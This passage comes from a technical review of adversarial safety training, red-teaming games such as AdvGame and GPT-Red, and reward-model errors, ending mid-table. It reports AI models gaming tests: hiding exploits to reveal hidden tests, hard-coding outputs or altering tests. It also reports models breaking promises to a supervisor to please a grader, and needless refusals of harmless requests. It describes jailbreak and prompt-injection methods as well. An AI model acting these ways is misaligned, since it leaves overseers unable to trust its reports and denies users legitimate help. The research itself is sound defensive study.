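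| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The full evaluation has 14 safety tests, of which 11 use fixed prompts and three use automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model. Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95 percent for the models that already had safety training. That figure matches the drop in Llama's failure rate on plain harmful requests, from 6.3 to 0.3 percent, though Llama already refused most of these requests.

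Liu and colleagues ran the adaptive methods only on the Qwen models, and in some cases these methods lowered the gains. X-Teaming, which attacks over several conversation turns, succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model in 44 of 50 test cases (88 percent) before training and 40 (80 percent) after.

Liu and colleagues preserved the models' conversational ability by mixing in supervised training on the models' own earlier answers to harmless requests. Without it, the largest Qwen model's AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. However, the extra training also made that model more vulnerable to attack, raising the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 27.2 to 37.2 percent.

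To measure the attacker's effect, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders without one. When both versions included supervised training, all five models did better on WildJailbreak if they had trained against an attacker. Attacks on the largest Qwen model succeeded 37.2 percent of the time after training with an attacker and 50.5 percent after training without one. But for the four models with earlier safety training, the attacker changed results on HarmBench's disguised prompts by 2 points or less. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, those four did slightly worse after training with an attacker.

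WildJailbreak also supplied the training requests, so some of the advantage there may not carry over to other prompts. The baseline trained only on requests that no attacker had rewritten, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed supply of disguised requests would have worked as well as an attacker that learned during training.

### Changing the judge

WildGuard produced the training rewards and judged much of the evaluation, which raises the same concern as Llama Guard did in GPO: the defenders may have simply learned to satisfy the judge. Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence against this.

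- They trained one model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard rated it safer on most tests than the model trained with WildGuard itself.
- Other judges scored the automated attacks, including GPT-4o for X-Teaming, and the success rates still fell.
- Four of the benchmarks come with their own labels.

The experiment with Qwen3Guard is the strongest of these, although two safety classifiers can share blind spots. The labels help less because they mark only whether a prompt is harmful, so a classifier still has to determine whether the model's answer is harmful.

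Paulus and colleagues later tested the published 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender with GPT-4o as the judge. Attack success fell from 31.6 percent for the original model to 16.8 percent for the defender on HarmBench, and from 69.6 to 41.1 percent on WildJailbreak. Much of the improvement therefore held up on these two benchmarks. On DAN, however, the rate was 36.3 percent for both models, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a drop from 39.0 to 22.2 percent. A difference between the judges could explain the discrepancy, but the two teams may also have run the test differently.

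### Arguments for separate models

Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, and Liu and colleagues found that it could learn both roles if they normalized the rewards for each role separately. Training took 44 to 48 percent longer than training a defender alone, close to the 50 percent increase in the number of examples processed.

Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Anyone who obtained the trained model could give it the attacker's instructions. A developer who trains a separate attacker can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

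They also argue that sharing parameters mixes up the two objectives. Training the defender to refuse may teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks, which would leave the defender with no difficult attacks to train on. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that the two roles' updates pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

Both teams found that safety-trained Llama often refused to act as an attacker. Paulus and colleagues solved this by using a Llama with its refusals removed, while Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on examples with written-out reasoning. Neither fix weakens the defender, because the attacker and defender are separate models.

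### A different goal for the attacker

Paulus and colleagues also reject the zero-sum reward, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Under that reward, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender poorly prepared for real attacks.

In AdvGame, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish leads to neither outcome, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

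Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are worse at assigning scores to single answers than at choosing the better of two. In safety, there is often no correct score to check against, and a judge may use its scale differently in different contexts. A model in training can exploit these inconsistencies.

In each AdvGame step, the attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge checks that each version keeps the intent of the original, then picks the better of the two answers to each. The judge compares the answers with the original request instead of the attacker's version, which makes a disguised request less likely to fool it.

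The attacker's two versions are then compared using the defender's better answer to each. This favors prompts that the defender handles badly even in its better answer. A version that changes the request's intent loses to one that keeps it.

For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]$$

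This is the DPO loss, except that the attacker writes the prompts during training and the defender writes both answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the loss on a pair starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626. The attacker's loss has the same form, with its two versions of the request in place of the two answers.

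The version with the best overall results also smooths training by generating prompts and answers with a moving average of each model's recent parameters instead of its latest ones.

### Which parts of AdvGame matter

Paulus and colleagues tested several versions of AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the Arena-Hard score, where higher is better, and attack success on three safety benchmarks, all in percent.

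| Model | Arena-Hard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.5 | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 52.2 | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't improve | 61.8 | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, answers scored singly | 56.3 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 60.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 51.5 | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

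AdvGame was far safer than Self-RedTeam, but it also had much more computing power. Liu and colleagues trained each Self-RedTeam model in about two to four hours on four GPUs, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type, or up to 768 GPU-hours.

Removing the moving average reduced safety the most. Without it, AdvGame was less safe than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still had separate attacker and defender models, a separate reward for the attacker, and pairwise judging, so those three features are not enough to explain its advantage.

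Replacing pairwise judgments with single scores more than tripled the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and lowered the Arena-Hard score. In this run, the same language model scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score was preferred. Rewards on the validation prompts looked better than with pairwise judging, but they aren't comparable because the two runs used different judges to compute them.

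Paulus and colleagues conclude that single scores are easier to exploit. Good validation rewards alongside poor benchmark results fit that explanation. Less accurate preferences could also have hurt the defender without any reward hacking, for example if the judge often gave both answers nearly the same score. Paulus and colleagues add that a better-designed reward model might partly solve the problem.

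No two of these runs differ only in whether the attacker and defender share parameters. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame with GRPO, which uses separate models but scores each answer on its own. The GRPO version was safer on all three benchmarks, most clearly on WildJailbreak, but it also used a much larger judge and a different reward for the attacker. The case for separate models in safety games therefore rests mostly on argument.

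The complete AdvGame system also did well against automated attacks that adapted to it. The success rate of PAIR, one such method, fell from 45.0 percent on the original Qwen model to 7.2 percent on AdvGame, compared with 37.2 percent on Self-RedTeam. AdvGame had no advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG, which produces unreadable text and succeeded 25.3 percent of the time against AdvGame and 23.4 percent against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's KL penalty keeps its attacker close to readable language, so its defender doesn't train on that kind of attack.

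### Whether the attacker needs to learn

In AdvGame, training the defender against an attacker that learned only to follow the required format produced most of the improvement. It lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 69.6 to 16.6 percent, while training against an attacker that kept improving lowered it to 8.5 percent. On HarmBench, the two results differed by only 0.4 points.

GPT-Red gives more support for training the attacker. It mainly concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The attacker model can test drafts on the defender model before submitting a final one. It earns a reward if the attack works and changes only what a real attacker could. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original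 task.

In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests outside its training data.

The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training as it found new strategies and the defender learned to resist them. Such swings could mean that the players were cycling through the same strategies, as they can in the theoretical games discussed earlier. To check, Wallace and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones. The defender's steady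 improvement on the outside tests is also evidence against cycling.

Training an attacker against a fixed defender works less well. Wallace and colleagues found that such attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on, and were more likely to repeat one strategy. Liu and colleagues also found this repetition when they had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 percent of the attacks with a fixed defender, while no tactic exceeded 30 percent with self-play.

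The attacker with a fixed defender also kept the intent of the original request only about 60 percent of the time, so some of its apparent successes may have come from changing the request instead of finding a weakness in the defender.

### Several defenders at once

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow set of strategies, even when the defender was learning too. Training against many defenders reduced the problem, because an attack that worked on one might fail on another, so the attacker had to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses. GPO and Self-RedTeam each used only one defender at a time, and GPO relied on an explicit reward for variety.

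Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this with nine frozen defenders. After training, they tried the attacks that had succeeded against each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which they take as a sign of variety. For GPO, by contrast, success against other models was supposed to show that the attacker had found real weaknesses. An attack that works on only one model can still expose a real problem in that model, but it may depend on a quirk that will disappear in the next version. Wallace and colleagues give no measurements from the early single-defender runs, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

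When a program checked whether the defender had followed its instructions, trained attackers often exploited ambiguous rules or edge cases in the program, which could then record a violation even though the defender had answered reasonably. The fault then lies in the task or the grader, and a defender trained on such cases learns to satisfy the program.

### Robustness to new attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. OpenAI said in its July announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), that its latest models had already reached the limit of common robustness tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore also wanted a stronger attacker for evaluation. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 more often than the human competitors had.

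OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model released in 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets from training, along with all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89 percent in the group where it did best.

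When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded. On one difficult category of attack, resistance rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red also wrote many of the training attacks, so its low success rate may partly reflect the model's earlier exposure to its methods. The human-written competition attacks are a more independent test. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, including one that an inspection found the grader had wrongly marked as successful. But the competitors wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

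The results also don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues do not report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The controlled experiment with frozen and learning attackers is better evidence for self-play, although it used a smaller defender.

### Needless refusals

The defender with the lowest attack success rate isn't always the most useful. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama without private reasoning, attacks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, but the model answered only 52.8 percent of the dataset's harmless requests written to look harmful. With private reasoning and supervised training, it answered 93.6 percent of those requests, and attacks succeeded 21.4 percent of the time.

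XSTest would have missed the problem. Its questions are harmless and plainly worded but contain alarming words, and the same Llama model answered 98.5 percent of them. Another defense, LLM-LAT, had the opposite pattern, answering 82.4 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests but only 0.4 percent of the XSTest questions. A developer needs both kinds of test to know whether a model refuses too much.

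Private reasoning helped less with Qwen. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 94.8 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 96.9 percent for the full method, but it was safer on the harmful ones. Wen and colleagues found that requiring the defender to write private reasoning damaged its general abilities, so MAGIC requires it only from the attacker. MAGIC's defender still loses reward for refusing harmless requests.

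AdvGame preserved general ability well. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 percent, and its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed almost the same. Paulus and colleagues describe the effect on compliance as a slight decrease. That is fair for Qwen, whose compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests fell from 100 to 94.4 percent, but Llama's fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent. Llama's compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4 to 88.0 percent over the same training.

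Training against prompt injection can discourage needless refusals more directly, because the defender usually has a legitimate task to finish. GPT-Red's defenders lose reward if they abandon that task whenever they see something suspicious. Wallace and colleagues say they measured needless refusals in GPT-5.6, but they give no figure.

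## Telling a solver's failure from a reward model's error

Most creators learn only from a grader's scores, so errors in those scores affect which prompts they write. A creator's objective determines which errors steer it toward a prompt and which it misses.

### What each creator seeks when the scores are wrong

Write the proxy reward as the true reward $u$ plus an error $e$:

$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

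This is an illustration, not a published result. In practice nobody can observe $u$ and $e$ separately.

A creator with the lowest-reward objective looks for prompts with a low average score, which is the average of $u$ plus the average of $e$. The average of $u$ is low if the solver answers badly or if the prompt has no good answer. The average of $e$ is low if the reward model underrates the answers, so this creator also seeks out prompts where good answers are underrated. It avoids prompts where the reward model overrates bad answers, because those answers get high scores, even though these are the errors that reward hacking exploits.

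The Bradley–Terry loss adds to the false alarms, because it lets a reward model score every answer to one prompt too low.

An error of that kind doesn't mislead a creator that maximizes regret, but errors that vary between answers do. The variance of the scores on a prompt is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,e)$$

so the scores can spread out because the answers differ in quality or because the errors differ.

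Suppose the solver gives six equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest and lowest of six such draws differ by 2.53 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest rewards is 1.27. The informativeness measure in eva would treat that gap as room for improvement, although it comes entirely from the reward model's errors. In the earlier batch of three prime-number prompts, the guessing question had a gap of 0.2 and an 8 percent chance of selection. A gap of 1.27 would raise its chance to 37 percent.

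Sampling more answers would not help, because the expected gap from error alone grows to 1.63 with twelve answers. Rescoring the same answers would not help either, because a reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time. If the six answers also varied in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the errors, the expected gap would be 1.79, and on average half of it would be a real difference in quality.

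| Reward model's error on a prompt | Lowest-reward creator | Regret creator |
|---|---|---|
| Underrates every answer equally | Favors the prompt | No effect |
| Overrates every answer equally | Avoids the prompt | No effect |
| Overrates only some bad answers | Tends to avoid the prompt | Usually favors the prompt |
| Underrates only some good answers | Tends to favor the prompt | May favor or overlook the prompt |

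The last entry depends on the other answers. If the reward model rates a good answer as low as the bad ones, the scores bunch together and hide a real weakness.

The effect of a reward model's error can also change during training. When a solver first discovers a trick that the reward model overrates, such as answering in Python, only some of its answers use it. A creator that looks for high regret would favor the prompt because of the reward gap between those answers and the rest. Once every answer uses the trick, the gap closes and the solver appears to have mastered the prompt.

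### Comparing the score with an independent check

To separate the solver's failures from the reward model's errors, somebody has to judge the same answers in another way.

| | Check rates the answer high | Check rates the answer low |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward high** | The answer is probably good, unless both graders make the same mistake | The reward model probably overrates the answer, and more training would encourage reward hacking |
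| **Proxy reward low** | The reward model probably underrates the answer, so the creator has found a false alarm | The solver probably failed, or the prompt has no good answer |

When both ratings are low, the next step is to look for a better answer, perhaps from an expert or a stronger model. If the prompt asks for the primes between 100 and 130, for example, a complete list would show that the solver had failed. If nobody can find a good answer, as when the prompt asks which prime someone is thinking of, the prompt is probably at fault.

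A lowest-reward creator mostly finds cases that belong in the bottom row, so a developer who checks only those cases will rarely see an overrated answer. The developer also needs to check answers that scored well. A regret creator makes this easier because each prompt it favors comes with a high-scoring answer to inspect.

When a solver rarely fails, most of the low scores from even a fairly accurate reward model can be false alarms. Suppose the solver fails on 2 percent of prompts, and the reward model gives low scores to 90 percent of the bad answers and 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 18 bad ones and 49 good ones get low scores, so 73 percent of the low scores are false alarms. That share rises as the solver improves, because fewer real failures remain.

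Suppose a second grader has the same error rates as the first, and the developer keeps only the answers that both rate low. If the two graders' mistakes are independent, false alarms fall to 13 percent of the remaining cases. But if the second grader repeats half of the first one's false alarms, false alarms still make up 60 percent.

### How a check can repeat the same mistake

Human labels are the most direct check, but reward models learn from them. If labelers prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn that preference, and new labels from similar people will seem to confirm its scores. Labelers with more time or expertise are more likely to catch the error.

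A second reward model is cheaper, but it may have been trained on similar data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people's opinions overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, and for income groups it was 0.91. Three of the seven came from the OpenAssistant project, which may account for some of the similarity. Survey opinions have no correct answers, so the result shows shared leanings but doesn't establish that reward models make the same factual mistakes.

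Executable tests don't depend on anyone's taste, but they check only what their author thought to test. A test that only checks whether every number in a list is prime would accept "101" as a complete list of the primes between 100 and 130. If a model from the solver's family wrote the test, it and the solver could misread the task in the same way.

A capable solver may also attack the test. When the testing organization METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

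### What reward models reward

Another approach is to study the reward model directly by editing answers and seeing how the score changes. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and propose reasons for the difference, such as a more confident tone. Another model then added the proposed feature to the low-scoring answer and removed it from the high-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

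Most plausible explanations failed this test. For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, GPT-4o's explanations passed 36 percent of the time. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of earlier edits, which raised the rate to up to 48 percent. A developer who reads a creator's prompts and guesses why the scores were low could easily be wrong too.

From 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method produced six features that the model may reward without good reason:

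- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or technical wording
- repetition of details from the user's question
- extra topics that the user did not ask about
- a more assertive tone
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

One example concerns a machine-learning model with an expected accuracy of about 70 percent. Changing "you can expect" to "you should expect" makes the answer more assertive without adding information. Statements of uncertainty are harder to judge, because honest ones can improve an answer. But in the published example, the edited answer gives "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question.

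He and colleagues then trained three reward models to prefer good answers over worse ones that contained these features. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose by 1.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced 60 to 71 percent of each gain, so targeting the six features accounts for less than half of the improvement.

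In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on cases where style and quality conflict. They built one test from chatbot users' votes on pairs of answers, choosing pairs where style could mislead a reward model. Five reward models agreed with the votes only 32.8 percent of the time on average, whereas guessing would score 50 percent. RM-Mistral-7B did worst, at 20.3 percent.

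These reward models compute a score as $w^\top h+b$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, and $w$ contains the weights on those numbers. For an attribute such as length or confidence, Liu and colleagues estimated the direction $C$ in which $h$ changes with that attribute. They then reduced the weight on that direction:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

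With $\lambda=1$, the edit removes all of the score's dependence on that direction. Combining several edits raised average agreement with the users' votes to 50.8 percent. The edited models no longer favored the wrong answers in these pairs, but on average they did little better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two solvers with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5, which played no part in the training rewards, judged the results. Lower numbers are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

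| Solver | Training reward | Quality, out of 10 | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
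| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original scores made Qwen's answers 21 percent longer but barely changed their judged quality. This fits *RewardExplainer*'s finding that the same reward model favors padding, although the two papers share two authors and so are not fully independent. Llama's quality improved about equally with either version, so for that solver the bias mainly added verbosity and sycophancy.

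A creator could not have reached these findings by writing prompts alone. It doesn't edit answers, so it can't separate the effect of padding from the effects of other differences between two answers. It also doesn't have users' votes to compare with the scores.

The game could still collect useful cases. A regret creator would favor prompts on which a padded answer scores higher than a plain one, and a lowest-reward creator would favor prompts on which short, correct answers score badly. But if nobody examined those answers, the game would only train the solver to write more padding.

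### When a bias comes with better answers

Developers often build preference data from the answers of the model they are training, which gives that model some influence over its own reward. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how a bias can spread this way even if the people or models comparing the answers don't favor it.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.2 percent of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 percent.

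A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favor the word "AI" itself. When Hahm and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning and DPO then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The skew did not come from a preference for the word "AI" in GPT-4.1. In another set of pairs with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the word 79.4 percent of the time. Human labelers who followed the same ranking procedure also produced skewed data. In 36.1 percent of their pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 1.3 percent only the rejected answer did. The labelers were choosing better answers, and those answers mentioned "AI" more often.

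Using a separate reward model did not stop the word "AI" from spreading. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models that preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. They drew several answers from the biased model and kept the one with the highest score, but "AI" still became more common as they drew more answers. The word did not spread when they trained a model whose answers were about equally good with or without it.

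The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, explains how a trait can spread without being rewarded. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight $w$ that averages one, and $s$ measures how strongly an answer displays the trait. The average trait level then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}[ws]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)$$

If half of the answers mention "AI", and they get a weight of 1.2 because they are better while the rest get 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the share mentioning "AI" rises from 50 to 60 percent. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in simulations where the reward depended on quality but not on the trait, and the equation closely tracked the trait's spread. The equation also implies that a trait cannot spread if no answer displays it.

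This case is hard to classify with the four-cell table. A check on overall quality would also rate the answers with "AI" as better, so they would fall in the cell where both ratings are high. The solver has the unwanted habit, but the reward model reinforces it by scoring quality correctly.

In the worst case, a creator would make the word spread faster. A regret creator would probably favor prompts containing "can you", because the solver's answers to them differ most in quality. It would select the trigger without flagging it as a problem, and training on more such prompts would reinforce the word. A person reading the selected prompts might notice the repeated phrase. Hahm and colleagues found it in a similar way, by looking for prompts whose answers fell into two clusters. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the prompts they flagged, but their method had a false positive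 rate of 56 percent.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between "AI" and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. Their results suggest that a small amount of skewed data could be enough. The bias still grew when 5 percent of the pairs mentioned "AI" only in the preferred answer and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. The method also worked with more serious biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

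### A solver that learns to please its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, another problem that scores can hide. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' wishes give the same answers and earn the same scores.

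Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a video game boat that circles to collect points. The boat is hacking its reward but has no concept of a grader. A programming model might decide not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and its answer would pass any check on code quality.

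To tell the two motives apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents and fine-tuned two copies of the model on different sets of them. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool that they needed to finish their task.

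They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used documents about harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, the company's leadership or the law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was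 strong on some tests and uncertain on others.

The method gave mostly correct results on models with known motives. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly, possibly because the original model already did.

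*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the main result did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on the model or the kind of task. The o3 experiments also concerned coding and a fictional code grader, so they don't show that an RLHF reward model has the same effect on conversation.

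A creator would have trouble finding this problem because a reward-seeking solver can score well on every prompt. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about training in general. Developers usually correct a bad habit by adding examples on which the habit fails, but a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences doesn't fail on those examples.

Writing the grader's supposed preferences into a prompt is not a reliable test either, because the solver may recognize it as a test and give the answer it expects the evaluator to want. Højmark and colleagues observed this with GPT-5.5, which treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user. They used fine-tuning partly to avoid this problem, but a creator that only writes prompts can't do the same.

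### Whether a creator's variety encourages reward-seeking

More varied training might make reward-seeking more common. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it is rare at first.

Suppose, for example, that a solver trains for 10,000 steps, split evenly among the kinds of task. A habit useful for only one kind gets 1,000 steps of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 steps if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every task gets 10,000 steps in both cases, so its advantage over specialized habits grows with the variety of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test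 the hypothesis.

Creator–solver games may produce the same conditions. Creators such as GPO's earn a reward for varied prompts, while the reward model usually stays the same during training. A solver that learns what the reward model scores highly could therefore use that knowledge on every prompt the creator writes.

This is an inference, and there seems to be no direct test of it. A creator's prompts may also be less varied than they look. GPO's creator rewrites harmful requests in many ways, but the solver can handle nearly all of them with a refusal. Useful general skills, such as careful reasoning, also work across many tasks and would benefit from variety. And a solver has to represent its grader before it can optimize for the grader's approval, but the small models in many of these games may represent it poorly.

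To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one solver with the same reward model and the same amount of compute, one on a fixed prompt set and the other on a creator's prompts. They could then give both copies conflicting beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 experiments, and see whether the copy trained with a creator sided with the grader more often.

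## Adversaries that attack the reward model, and ways to repair it

Some adversaries keep the prompts fixed and search for answers that the reward model misjudges. This tests the reward model directly and can uncover bad answers with high scores, which a creator that aims for the lowest reward tends to avoid. But these adversaries don't explore new prompts, so they can miss errors that appear only on unfamiliar ones.

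*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2016 proposal to search for cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree. The 2016 paper did not implement this search, and asking people to judge every candidate answer would be expensive. Later systems mostly label bad answers automatically, so labeling mistakes can end up in the repaired reward model.

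### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two opposing models using a frozen reward model. The hacker is a language model that learns to write answers with high proxy rewards. The auditor is a small neural network that estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good rather than exploitative. Its input is the reward model's activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes its score. Two answers with the same score can have very different activations, so the activations may contain evidence that is missing from the score.

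The hacker's reward is $R+0.5\log A$ minus a KL penalty, where $R$ is the score and $A$ is the probability the auditor gives that an answer is genuine. The auditor term subtracts 0.05 from the reward when $A$ is 90 percent and 1.5 when it is 5 percent, so the hacker has to find answers that raise $R$ without lowering $A$ much. The auditor trains on the hacker's latest answers and on up to 1,000 older ones that it had failed to catch, which keeps it from forgetting earlier tricks.

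In the second stage, a solver goes through RLHF with the reward

$$R_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ punishes low values of $A$ more severely. Suppose the solver lists the primes between 100 and 130 twice, once correctly and once in a longer answer that includes 119, and the reward model gives both answers 0.9. In one of Beigi and colleagues' tests, the auditor's average output was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploitative ones. With those values and $\gamma=2$, the correct list keeps a reward of 0.71 and the other answer only 0.04.

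The formula works only if the scores are never negative. An exploitative answer with a score of −1 would have a gated reward of −0.04, better than the −0.79 for a genuine answer with the same score. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to rescale them first. The gate also only shrinks rewards, so it can't correct the score of a good answer that the reward model underrates.

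### Gating compared with retraining

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of reward hacking. In the sycophancy test, the solver gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the length test, it pads its summaries. In code gaming, it can see a program's tests and passes them by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Helpfulness is a score, length is in tokens, and the other results are percentages.

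| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
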